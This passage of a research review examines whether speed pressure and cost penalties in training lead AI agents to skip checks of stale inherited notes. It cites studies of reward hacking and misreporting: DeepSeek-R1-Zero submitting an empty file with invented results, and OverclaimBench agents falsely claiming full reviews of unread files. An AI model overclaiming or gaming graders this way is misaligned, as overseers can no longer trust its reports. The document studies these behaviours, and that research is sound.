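Still, a score of 150 out of 150 makes the rule look more precise than it is. With two checks and three constraints, an agent that followed the rule but otherwise chose at random would check the stale one two times in three. Agents did better because they almost always opened the stale constraint, on the discount, and the one on onboarding, and ignored the one on referral rewards. With only one check, agents overall chose the onboarding constraint more often than the stale one. GPT-5.6 Sol found the stale memory in 12% of those episodes, but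 Haiku 4.5 found it in 96%.

By day 79, the competitor had cut its prices twice. A discount was the obvious response, and the only thing prohibiting it was the stale constraint in this store. Checking the constraint most relevant to the decision therefore meant checking the stale one. Nakayashiki notes that the rule's precision is unknown when these are different constraints.

Suppose the supplier agent has two checks and follows the rule. It opens the delivery report that bars vendor B and the safety test that excludes vendor C, and finds that both still hold. The stale note is the one about vendor A having the parts in stock, which the agent skips because it contains no prohibition. An agent that checked the basis of its own plan would have done better. The rule would also be less useful in a store with forty prohibitions, since checking two at random would include a particular stale one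 only 5% of the time.

The sentence is therefore a rough substitute for ranking claims by the loss that a check could prevent. It corrects a specific habit of paying too little attention to prohibitions. The instruction to check limits with a newer record worked much better, which suggests combining relevance with evidence of change. But only one memory in that store was a limit with a newer record, so the instruction practically told agents which memory to check.

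### Choosing to check at all

Nakayashiki mainly tested how agents would use a fixed allowance, though they could decline to check anything. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) tested whether models identify claims that need checking. They call their test the Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark, but *Plan Pointers* calls it the Memory Commitment Benchmark.

Each scenario contains a piece of information from an earlier conversation and a later situation in which it might be useful. The model can store the information permanently, use it only for the current task, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. For instance, a restaurant's opening hours need checking if someone wants to rely on them a month later. The main test has 70 scenarios, and human annotators judged that 18 of them required a check.

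Li and colleagues tried three prompts that asked for a label. One only defined the four choices, another added five general rules, and the third added worked examples. A fourth prompt asked the model to call one of four tools. The table gives the number of needed checks each model chose, out of 18, followed by the number of unneeded checks. These counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Definitions only | With rules | With examples | Tool call |
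|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 / 19 | 17 / 4 | 17 / 7 | 14 / 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 / 5 | 18 / 5 | 17 / 4 | 10 / 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 / 13 | 17 / 18 | 15 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13 / 8 | 16 / 9 | 15 / 3 | 1 / 0 |

With the rules and examples, three of the models made more of the needed checks. Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve on needed checks, but the rules cut its unneeded checks from 19 to 4 without reducing the needed ones. A good efficiency instruction should have this effect, and the rules achieved it by describing which facts needed checking, without an instruction to check less. Under the same rules, Qwen3.5-9B made more needed and unneeded checks, so a prompt that makes one model more selective may only make another check more.

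The last column is more worrying because the models chose fewer checks when they had to call a tool than when they only had to write a label. The two small models went from choosing a check in most of the scenarios that needed one to choosing a check in one scenario each, and Sonnet 4.6 fell from 16 to 10. However, the tool prompt was worded differently from the others and left out the rules, so the tools may not be responsible. Until someone runs the test with matching prompts that Li and colleagues recommend, a model's description of what it would check is poor evidence of how it will act.

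The benchmark also can't show whether checking improved the outcome, because it records only the model's choice and never carries out the check. A model could score 80% just by giving the most common correct answer for each type of scenario. For example, checking was correct in nine of the ten scenarios about facts that change over time.

### A limit on checks and a request to hurry

Nakayashiki's experiments support fairly firm conclusions, for these models in these scenarios, that agents often leave a decisive prohibition unchecked when they can make only a few checks, and that a small change in wording can redirect their checks. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis plans before the runs began and released the episodes from the main experiments. But one author wrote the scenarios and ran all the replications. The memory stores are small and scripted, and an experimenter decided what counted as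 true. An independent team using notes from real agents could find a weaker or stronger effect.

Nakayashiki's results are hard to apply to instructions to hurry, mainly because a limit and an instruction give an agent different reasons to skip a check. Under Nakayashiki's limit, an agent gained nothing by leaving a check unused. An agent told to work efficiently might have access to all six records but see each one it opens as a small failure to follow the instruction. If it stopped after two, the fall from 88.7% to 17.0% might be a reasonable guide. It could also open none, or ignore the instruction and open all six.

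Nakayashiki's prompts described the analyst's time as limited and the inherited memories as "generally reliable". Both descriptions could discourage checking, but they appeared in every episode, so the results can't show whether they had any effect.

None of these studies varied an instruction to be quick while also giving agents a stale inherited claim. No other study that does both has turned up, though one may exist, since most work on stale agent memories is only a few months old. Nakayashiki's discount scenario would need few changes for such an experiment. Agents could open as many of the six records as they liked, and half the agents would get an extra sentence asking them to finish quickly. Nakayashiki chose the original sample size to give an 89% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, and even going from two checks to three made a larger difference than that. The experiment would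 also need episodes in which the prohibition still held, because a hurried agent that opened fewer records there and decided equally well would have saved time without doing harm.

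## What training rewards for speed do to checking

Training can also pressure a model to be quick. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common. If each token, tool call or second lowers the score, the model learns to use fewer of them.

### A price on every step

The simplest reward of this kind is

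R = success − λ × cost

Success is 1 if the grader accepts the result and 0 if it doesn't. Cost is a number of steps, tokens or seconds, and λ (lambda) is the amount of success the developer would give up to save one step, token or second.

Suppose a developer trains the supplier agent with this reward and counts each check as one unit. Rereading vendor A's unchanged price list never changes the order, so it lowers the reward whenever λ is above zero. Opening vendor B's delivery report corrects the order in 7.2% of tasks (90% of the 8% in which the note is wrong, as before). This check raises expected success by 0.072 if the grader notices every wrong order, but by only 0.0036 if the grader notices one in twenty. The table shows which checks a reward-maximising agent would still make.

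| λ | Another look at A's price list | B's report, if the grader notices every wrong order | B's report, if it notices one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| 0.005 | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| 0.1 | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The middle row uses the company's true costs ($2 against $400). Even with these costs, the agent skips the check on vendor B if its reward counts only a twentieth of the loss, as in the earlier example.

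A small λ can also do more harm than the table suggests because, as *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) notes, many training methods respond to differences between rewards within a group of attempts, not to their absolute size. GRPO, a widely used example, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.

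Suppose half of the attempts at each task open vendor B's report, and opening it always reveals whether the note is stale. When the note is right, every attempt succeeds, and the attempts differ only in their speed penalty. Dividing by the spread gives −1 to attempts that checked and +1 to the others, however small λ is. When the note is stale, the scores are roughly reversed. Across all tasks, checking scores about −0.84 on average. This is a worst case, because real attempts also fail for unrelated reasons, which widens the spread and weakens the penalty for checking.

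### Shorter reasoning and fewer rechecks

Many penalties for using more computation apply to the length of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes some that are more lenient on long answers, some that adjust to the model's accuracy during training, and some that aim for a length stated in the prompt.

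In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 3,939 mathematics problems, penalising only answers above a target length. Their method raises the penalty's weight, λ, when answers are too long on average and lowers it when they are short enough. They counted words such as "recheck", "double-check" and "wait" in the smaller model's answers to competition problems. During training, this 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, and the count fell from 9.38 words per answer to 3.69.

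Rechecking words fell by 61% and length by 63%, so their rate stayed at about 0.6 per thousand tokens. The penalty seems to have cut rechecking about as much as everything else. This fits the objection in *APR* (2026) that penalties on total length apply equally to redundant passages and necessary steps. The words are a rough measure, though, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

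Most of the lost rechecks apparently made no difference to the graded answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics competitions went from 33.1% to 33.9%. The model also improved on general science and knowledge questions, but part of that gain may come from giving more usable answers, since it originally scored 17.2% on GPQA, a four-option science test where guessing would score 25%.

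The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, lost more accuracy. With a target of 12,000 tokens, its average on the competitions fell by about one percentage point. The table shows the results with a stricter target of 8,000 tokens.

| Test | Change in length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | −44% | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | −37% | 80.8% | 76.6% |
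| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | −34% | 74.6% | 66.5% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | −40% | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| GPQA (science) | −31% | 65.8% | 64.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −28% | 74.0% | 73.9% |

The loss was smallest on the easiest competition and two to three times as large on the two hardest. The model lost little on unfamiliar subjects, perhaps because it already used far fewer tokens on those questions. Li and colleagues did not count words that signal rechecking for this model, so its errors may come from skipped checks or other skipped steps.

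### Penalties on tool calls

A penalty on tool calls matters more than a penalty on words for an agent with inherited notes, because the agent has to make a call to open a record. In an early example, *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with a search tool and gave the highest reward to correct answers that used the fewest searches.

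One group of researchers multiplied the reward for a correct answer by an efficiency score. When they added the two instead, the model learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls, even when its answers were wrong. The formula R = success − λ × cost has the same weakness. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on a hard task and needs ten calls at a λ of 0.01, its expected reward is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so it does better by giving up at once for a reward of 0.

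The table compares models trained only for accuracy with models trained for both accuracy and fewer searches, using a method called PPO. The training data included Natural Questions but not 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages.

| Model and test | Searches, accuracy only | Searches, with penalty | Correct, accuracy only | Correct, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
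| 3B, Natural Questions | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 3B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.68 | 1.05 | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 4.12 | 1.87 | 32.6% | 36.3% |

The 7B model cut its searches by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy, and it did better on the unfamiliar test. The 3B model got worse on both tests. Model size doesn't fully explain this difference, because the pattern changed when the models were trained with GRPO. With that training, the penalty raised the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 40.4% to 44.4%, but lowered the 7B model's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 34.0% to 31.1% as the 7B model's searches fell from 2.5 to 0.9.

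A model can also make new mistakes while its average score stays about the same. On 6.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, the 7B model trained with PPO and the penalty was right and the accuracy-only model was wrong. The reverse was true on 6.9%. Some of these differences would appear between any two training runs, but a similar score doesn't show that the model dropped only useless searches.

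Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that a uniform penalty can suppress useful calls on hard questions. Their method collects 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them without tools, and multiplies the reward of each attempt by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of attempts that failed, c is the number of tool calls in the attempt, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If most attempts fail, d is close to 1 and the penalty for extra calls is almost zero.

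In a test with a 7B model, removing this penalty from training raised tool calls on one set of questions from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the accuracy score from 54.1 to 51.2. A moderate penalty therefore reduced tool calls and improved accuracy, but Chen and colleagues found that very large values of β reduced accuracy.

Even this method could remove the check on vendor B. When the note is right, every attempt succeeds, so d is 0 and the full penalty applies. At the default β of 1, an attempt with one extra call keeps only 37% of its reward. When the note is stale, only attempts that open the report are correct, and they receive no penalty. The agent can't tell beforehand whether the note is stale. If it always checks, its reward averages about 0.41, compared with 0.92 if it never checks. This assumes that some other attempts at the same task skip the check. The method protects calls on tasks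 that are usually hard, but a stale note makes an easy task fail only occasionally.

### Economy that a good grader can support

Agents trained without a penalty for unnecessary tool calls can make far more than they need. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a chemistry agent whose reward counted only how many of the required tool calls it made. It averaged 18.33 calls per question when about three would have been enough. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97% of attempts the agent used up its allowance without answering. With a reward that also penalised unnecessary calls, it made about three per question and always finished.

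That reward could remove waste safely because the grader had a list of the required calls for each question, so leaving one out lowered the score. Even so, the share of required tools used fell from 98% with the original agent to 90% under one version of the new reward.

The search studies have a weaker form of this protection. Their questions have known answers, so skipping a necessary search often produces a wrong answer and a lower reward. Fewer tool calls can also be a sign of better judgment. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that its strongest agents reasoned longer before each step and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded.

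These results are good evidence that training can teach an agent to make fewer tool calls without skipping necessary checks, if the grader would detect a missed check. None of the studies included outdated inherited notes. A grader that compares the supplier agent's order with the stale note would approve the wrong vendor, so a penalty on tool calls would teach the agent to skip the check without lowering the measured success rate.

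### When another agent bears the loss

Checking is especially easy to undervalue when someone else benefits from it. Economists call it moral hazard when people take too little care because others bear part of the loss. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) models this as a game for two agents.

Each of two agents must choose from a list of options with public values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can identify the unsafe option, by making a query. An agent that queries loses 0.10 and gives up the turn in which it could have earned 0.35 by answering a question of its own. It can then post a warning for its partner. If both agents query, warn each other and choose well, they earn 0.55 each. If both do only their own work, they earn 0.35 each, because in the standard game the option that looks best is always the unsafe one.

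Without special training, models varied widely in how often they made the query. GPT-5.6 Sol always made it, and the pair always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 queried 90% of the time, Claude Fable 5 only 27%, and several small open models almost never. Some models queried often but failed to pass on what they learned. For example, Gemma-2-2B queried 78% of the time, but useful information reached its partner in only 9% of cases.

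Malenfant then varied the penalty for a query. Sol still queried 99% of the time when the penalty was 0.15, but only 4% of the time when it was 0.40. This was sensible, because above 0.30 both agents earn more by doing their own work. Fable 5 queried only 6% of the time at 0.15, even though querying would still have benefited the pair.

A separate experiment isolated the effect of who benefits from a query. A scripted partner ensured that a query would always turn failure into success, which was worth 1.0 to the pair. With a query penalty of 0.10, querying reduced the agent's reward by 0.45 in total, including the reward it gave up. An agent maximizing only its own reward should therefore query if its share of the benefit was above 45%. Across nine penalty sizes, Sol never queried when its share was slightly below the break-even share and always did when it was slightly above.

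Other models made queries that would lower their own reward but help the pair. Fable 5 made 98% of these queries, and Opus 4.8 made 46%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and in some of their explanations they put protecting the partner first. A model can therefore still check for someone else's benefit despite an explicit incentive against it, at least when the incentive is only in the prompt.

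Several methods of adapting the models changed how much they checked. Training on scripted examples of querying and warning raised the success rate of one small model, SmolLM3-3B, from 0.9% to 64.7%. This shows that a model can learn to check from examples, but those examples included no penalty for checking. The study's reinforcement learning did not use the game's payoff either, so the study can't show how training with a penalty for checking affects a model.

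The closest test of that used GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to increase its score in the game without changing the model itself. For Muse Spark 1.1, GEPA raised the success rate from 22.2% to 100% while queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts included the shortcut of assuming that the option with the highest value was unsafe and choosing the next one. An agent that does this can also answer its own question and earn up to 1.0, almost twice what it could earn by querying.

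Malenfant then kept the new prompts but changed the game. Success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the public values, and to 0% when the lowest-value option was unsafe. With the original prompt, success was 89.1% and 100% under the same changes. One of the three optimised prompts for Opus 4.8 kept the queries and succeeded in every version of the game, while the two that had dropped them failed like Muse's.

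An agent trained on tasks in which inherited notes are always right could learn a similar shortcut and trust every note without checking it. It would save time and score perfectly until a note went out of date.

### Rewards for looking finished

Training could discourage checking even if checks took no time or effort. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that training usually rewards a substitute for what people want, such as a high user rating instead of real help. If a grader reads only an agent's final report, a thorough check can go unrewarded, and a check that finds a problem can make the report look worse.

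Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), based mostly on his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks. He describes agents that stopped early, claimed to have finished, and tended to skip the parts where a gap would be hard to see. Some made up time constraints as an excuse. He suspects the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. This is one expert's experience with models that are no longer current, and he used them in ways that probably made such problems more common.

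Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that a grader may prefer a report that claims to be complete over one that admits a gap. They did not test whether this causes agents to overstate their work, but they cite two sources in support. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, even at the expense of honesty. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

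*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly by reinforcement learning, took shortcuts such as skipping verification or reading hidden answers in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. In one run, R1-Zero noticed that an automatic checker never opened the file containing its trained model. It submitted an empty file along with invented results, and explained that it was "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The prompt set no deadline, although the harness stopped runs after 15 minutes.

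DeepSeek's published reward for R1-Zero was based on correct answers and formatting but not length, so this is some evidence that agents can learn shortcuts without an explicit penalty for effort. However, the two models shared only a base model and all their later training differed, and the 13.9% includes several kinds of shortcut besides skipped checks.

### Telling the two causes apart

Either a penalty for time spent or a reward for apparent success can lead an agent to skip the check on vendor B, but they should affect its other checks differently. The time penalty removes redundant checks first, whereas an agent rewarded for a convincing report has reason to keep any check that looks impressive, even a fourth run of a test that has already passed.

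| Behaviour after training | Cost penalty only | Reward for apparent success only |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant checks that look good in a report | Fewer | The same or more |
| Needed checks that the grader can't see | Fewer | Fewer if they might reveal a problem |
| False claims to have checked | No direct reason to change | More |
| Effect of making checks free during training | Checking recovers | Little change |

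Real training often combines the two. Greenblatt mentions a length penalty, or the risk of running out of room, as a possible reason for agents to stop early. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) shows how this can happen without an obvious penalty. Its agent learns to judge whether programs are correct, and 85% of the programs in training are wrong. If the reward depended only on the verdict, the agent could reject every program without testing any and be right 85% of the time. Runs that reach the token limit get no reward, so long tests are risky and the limit works like a length penalty, even though tokens aren't penalized individually.

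Changing the prompt of a finished model may not reveal the cause either. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that these behaviours are closer to reflexes than to a pursuit of reward, because they persist when the user clearly doesn't want them. An agent with such a reflex might skip checks even if told that checking carried no penalty and that someone would inspect its work.

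A better test would train four copies of one model on supplier tasks in which 8% of the notes are stale. Two copies would have a penalty on tool calls and two would not. Within each pair, one copy's grader would read only the final report, and the other's would compare the order with the current records. Training would have to exclude runs that reached the token limit, because counting them as failures would give all four copies a reason to hurry. If checking fell only in the copies with the penalty, the penalty would be the likely cause. If it fell whenever the grader read only the report, even without a penalty, lowering the penalty weight λ would not be enough to restore it.

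## What production agents check, and what happened when vendors asked for brevity

Outsiders can't inspect the rewards used to train a commercial model, but some of the instructions that vendors add after training are public. OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompting guides, and users have posted copies of the prompts from the companies' coding tools. These documents include many requests to do less, often alongside requests to check more.

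### Instructions about looking twice

OpenAI's Codex includes a prompt for GPT-5.1. Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md* reproduces it from version 0.152.0, the latest version on 1 September 2026. One line reads, "Do not waste tokens by re-reading files after calling apply_patch on them" (apply_patch is the tool that edits files). OpenAI's reason is that a failed edit would have returned an error. The line removes a redundant check, since the agent already has evidence that the edit worked. It would not stop an agent from opening a delivery report for the first time.

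In the same prompt, OpenAI tells the agent that it needn't re-read a project's standing instructions, because the harness has already included them. This is less safe in a long session, since somebody could edit them after it begins. OpenAI also asks the agent to hold off on tests while a user is approving its actions, because tests "take time to run and slow down iteration". If the agent works without approvals, it may run tests freely.

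OpenAI's guides for later models are similarly mixed. The recommended prompt in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells an agent to stop if it keeps re-reading the same files "without clear progress", but also to put "correctness, clarity, and reliability over speed". *Using GPT-6.2*, as of 2 December 2026, includes the line "Do not second guess yourself" in advice about making reversible assumptions when a detail is unclear. Another sample prompt on the page tells the agent to check, before finishing, that its work "fully satisfies what the user asked for". A supplier agent could follow both instructions by confirming that it had placed an order, without checking whether it should have excluded vendor B.

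Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* may contain the riskiest wording for inherited claims. In early December 2026, it still included this line for Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes thinks for too long: "Avoid revisiting decisions unless you encounter new information that directly contradicts your reasoning." This is sensible advice for an agent that keeps changing its mind. But if an agent treats the exclusion of vendor B as a decision already made, it will encounter the contradicting information only if it opens the delivery report.

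Elsewhere on the same page, Anthropic gives advice that would encourage agents to recheck earlier work, such as "Never speculate about code you have not opened." When a new session takes over a long coding job, Anthropic suggests having it read the progress notes and then run a basic test of the program before adding features. That test could expose a note that wrongly describes a feature as working. For agents that handle payments or financial records, Anthropic recommends a rule that an agent may report a check as done "only if a tool result in this session showed it", and must otherwise "name who told you about it". An agent could obey this rule without checking anything, but its report would then show that it was relying on someone else's check.

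Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, for a model released in July 2026, advises developers to delete general verification instructions. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 already verifies its own work, so these instructions lead to "over-verification", and removing them saves tokens without reducing quality. The page includes no figures for these claims. One sample prompt includes the instruction "do not use subagents to verify or double-check your own work". The advice concerns work the agent has just done itself, but a developer who follows it could delete a line that also prompted the agent to check its inherited notes.

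Claude Code's prompt has changed several times. A 2025 version included an instruction that a subagent's outputs "should generally be trusted", which directly discourages the main agent from checking the claims it inherits. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) describes how Anthropic softened several other rules that September. One of them, "After working on a file, just stop", became an instruction to "briefly confirm that you have completed the task", which doesn't require the agent to check its work first.

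Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It moved the instructions on verification and code review into separate files, which the agent loads when it considers them relevant. Pressure to be quick could therefore affect whether an agent reads the instructions on checking.

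Most of these lines are worded more carefully than a plain "be quick", and several name a specific check that is usually redundant. Vendors rarely publish how a single line affects an agent's behaviour, but Anthropic did in April 2026, after one of its lines caused problems.

### Three attempts to save time in Claude Code

During March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to reduce waiting or the amount of text.

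| Change | In effect | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Older reasoning cleared from sessions after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug made the agent forgetful and repetitive |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The word limits are the clearest example of an instruction to be efficient. Anthropic expected its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, to be wordy, so it told the agent to keep text between tool calls to at most 25 words and final responses to at most 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the limits internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation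 showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits four days after introducing them.

A small test can easily miss a drop of this size. Cavaglione's test of terse replies found a similar drop but was too small to distinguish it from chance. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 1,350 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 93% to 90%. So small tests that find no harm from brevity don't contradict Anthropic's result.

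This case does not show that brevity made the agent check less. Anthropic measured the quality of the work and did not report how many files the agent opened or how many tests it ran. The agent could have skipped checks, or made the same checks but planned less well, since a model can use the text between tool calls to work out its next step. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the limits "in combination with other prompt changes". The result came from one evaluation out of several, though similar drops in two models make chance a less likely explanation.

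The change in default effort affected more people for longer. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made the agent slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. When users complained, Anthropic added notices and a clearer menu for changing the setting, but most users kept the default, so the pressure to be quick came from a setting they had not chosen. Anthropic again did not isolate any effect on checking.

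Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent could still see what it had done but not why, so its own earlier decisions were much like inherited claims without evidence. The bug also prevented the system from reusing its cache, which probably raised costs even though the change was meant to save money. Anthropic believes the cache problem explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

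### Shorter tool output at GitHub

GitHub saw a similar result when it shortened what its coding agent, Copilot, reads. It tested RTK, a utility that trims command output before the agent sees it. When the missing text mattered, the agent reopened the original output or reran the command. The average task took longer and used more tokens, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

GitHub then built its own compressor. Early versions cut so much that the agent completed fewer tasks and cost more. For example, GitHub stopped shortening the output of a command that lists code changes after agents kept returning to the full version. The final compressor leaves source code alone, shortens only repetitive material such as installation logs, and keeps the original available. In offline tests, agents almost never opened the originals, and GitHub found no significant loss of task success.

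These agents fetched information again because they could tell that something was missing. This suggests that pressure to be brief doesn't always prevent agents from rereading, at least when they can see a gap. With a stale note, nothing appears to be missing. GitHub could treat rare use of the originals as a good sign because it also measured task success, but an agent that rarely opens the records behind its notes might not know that it needs them.

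GitHub also used Copilot to halve the length of a prompt about launching helper agents. The shorter version turned cautious advice about parallel work into a rigid rule, so agents that could have worked at the same time ran one after another. Offline tests missed the problem, and GitHub found it only in an experiment with users. It concluded that a shorter prompt can remove an untested behaviour "without anyone noticing". Agents could stop re-checking inherited notes in the same way, since neither GitHub nor Anthropic mentions testing for this in these accounts.

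### Reviews that left files unread

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, which measures how much agents check when nobody hurries them. This gives a baseline for judging whether hurried agents check less. Its five tasks ask an agent to review a set of files. In one, the agent decides whether a payments service is ready for release, and in another it vets a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, and the prompts include no deadline.

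Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, leaving 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool returned at least one line found only in that file. Even by this very lenient standard, agents left at least one requested file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report misled the reader by claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

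Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files. The table shows how often agents missed them.

| Coverage and final report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

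Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. The false claim itself doesn't explain this difference, since runs that admitted a gap missed even more. Whether the agent had read the evidence mattered most. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when every relevant line had appeared in their context and 1.8% otherwise. Similarly, Nakayashiki's agents rarely made the right decision about a stale prohibition unless they had opened its record.

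The false claims matter most to whoever relies on the report next. At most 366 runs could have truthfully claimed a full review, while 409 claimed one falsely, so at least 53% of the claims of a full review in this experiment were false. If a later session inherited a claim of a full review, the probability p that it was wrong would be far above the 8% in the vendor B example. Not every false claim would affect a decision, but checking the claim would often be worth doing.

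These rates don't apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could bias comparisons between models. A language model judged the final reports, but the researchers used each agent's tool calls to measure directly which files it had touched.

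The results are also an uncertain base rate for agents under no pressure to work quickly, because the agents may have received instructions about brevity or checking that the researchers did not write. Each commercial model ran in its own vendor's product, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each product supplied its own system prompt, which the researchers did not vary.

At least one such instruction seems to have affected what agents did. Smyth and colleagues cite a July 2026 bug report in which a user wrote that Claude Code instructed only Opus 5 not to launch subagents unless the user asked. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Opus 5 appeared not to use them unless explicitly asked.

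The product may also have affected how agents reported gaps. In incomplete runs, the seven models in Claude Code neither mentioned the gap nor claimed a full review 0% to 22% of the time, compared with 30% to 66% for the five models in other products. But the models in Claude Code often falsely claimed a full review instead (52% to 74% of incomplete runs). Training by Anthropic can't fully explain the difference between products, because four of the seven models in Claude Code came from other developers. To measure the effect of the system prompts, researchers would need to run the same model in the same product with different prompts.

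Newer models might report their work more accurately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Prompts may also help. *The mental shift*, a guide for users, says Anthropic advises telling the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before reporting progress. The guide also says this instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports in Anthropic's tests, but this account is secondhand and gives no figures.

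### When subagents do the reading

Delegation should make it easier to read everything, because several agents can divide the files among themselves. But it also means the main agent receives more claims from other agents. *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, an independent guide to Claude Code, warns that a subagent's final response reports what it intended to do, which may differ from what it did.

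Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 additional runs with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. Half of the runs required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and the other half prohibited it, with the same tasks and files. In both model families, requiring subagents increased the share of runs that touched every file, although the increase was not statistically significant for GPT-5.6-terra.

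When reviews remained incomplete despite delegation, the models were no more likely to say so. Each of the six models failed to disclose the gap in at least 83% of its incomplete reviews. Delegation raised this nondisclosure rate for the Claude models, while the rate stayed near 100% for the GPT models. Subagents may have overstated what they had read, and the main agents may have repeated those claims. Alternatively, delegation may have changed which reviews remained incomplete, so that those with and without delegation were not fully comparable. The published results don't separate these possibilities.

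There is some direct evidence that an agent may pass on such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of the draft by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions. The review states that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", based on internal reports and preliminary measurements. Anthropic calls the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to study settings with several agents, but it does not publish how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims.

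Other tests in the system card show Opus 5 checking inherited material very well. In one, Anthropic gave the model existing data analysis code with a flaw in either the dataset or how the code handled it, and the model found the flaw every time. In another, a teammate supplied a command that would not have worked and asked the model to do something similar. It almost always read the documentation before running anything. The model had good reason to look where these errors were, because they were in small collections of files or in the material the task was about, while the supplier agent has less reason to open a file on a vendor it has already ruled out.

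Anthropic also tested whether models investigate confusing evidence before taking an action such as removing a computer from service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem. But the right conclusion was always to take no action, so a model that tends not to act could score well without investigating the evidence thoroughly.

Internal users of early versions of Opus 5 saw it repeatedly re-verify answers, especially at higher effort, while external users reported that it sometimes investigated a request too little. These are informal impressions from different groups, and Anthropic notes that such feedback did not always match its measurements. Still, they are consistent with an agent that checks the wrong things, in which case lowering the effort setting might reduce the repeated checks without improving the investigation.

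### What shows up in real sessions

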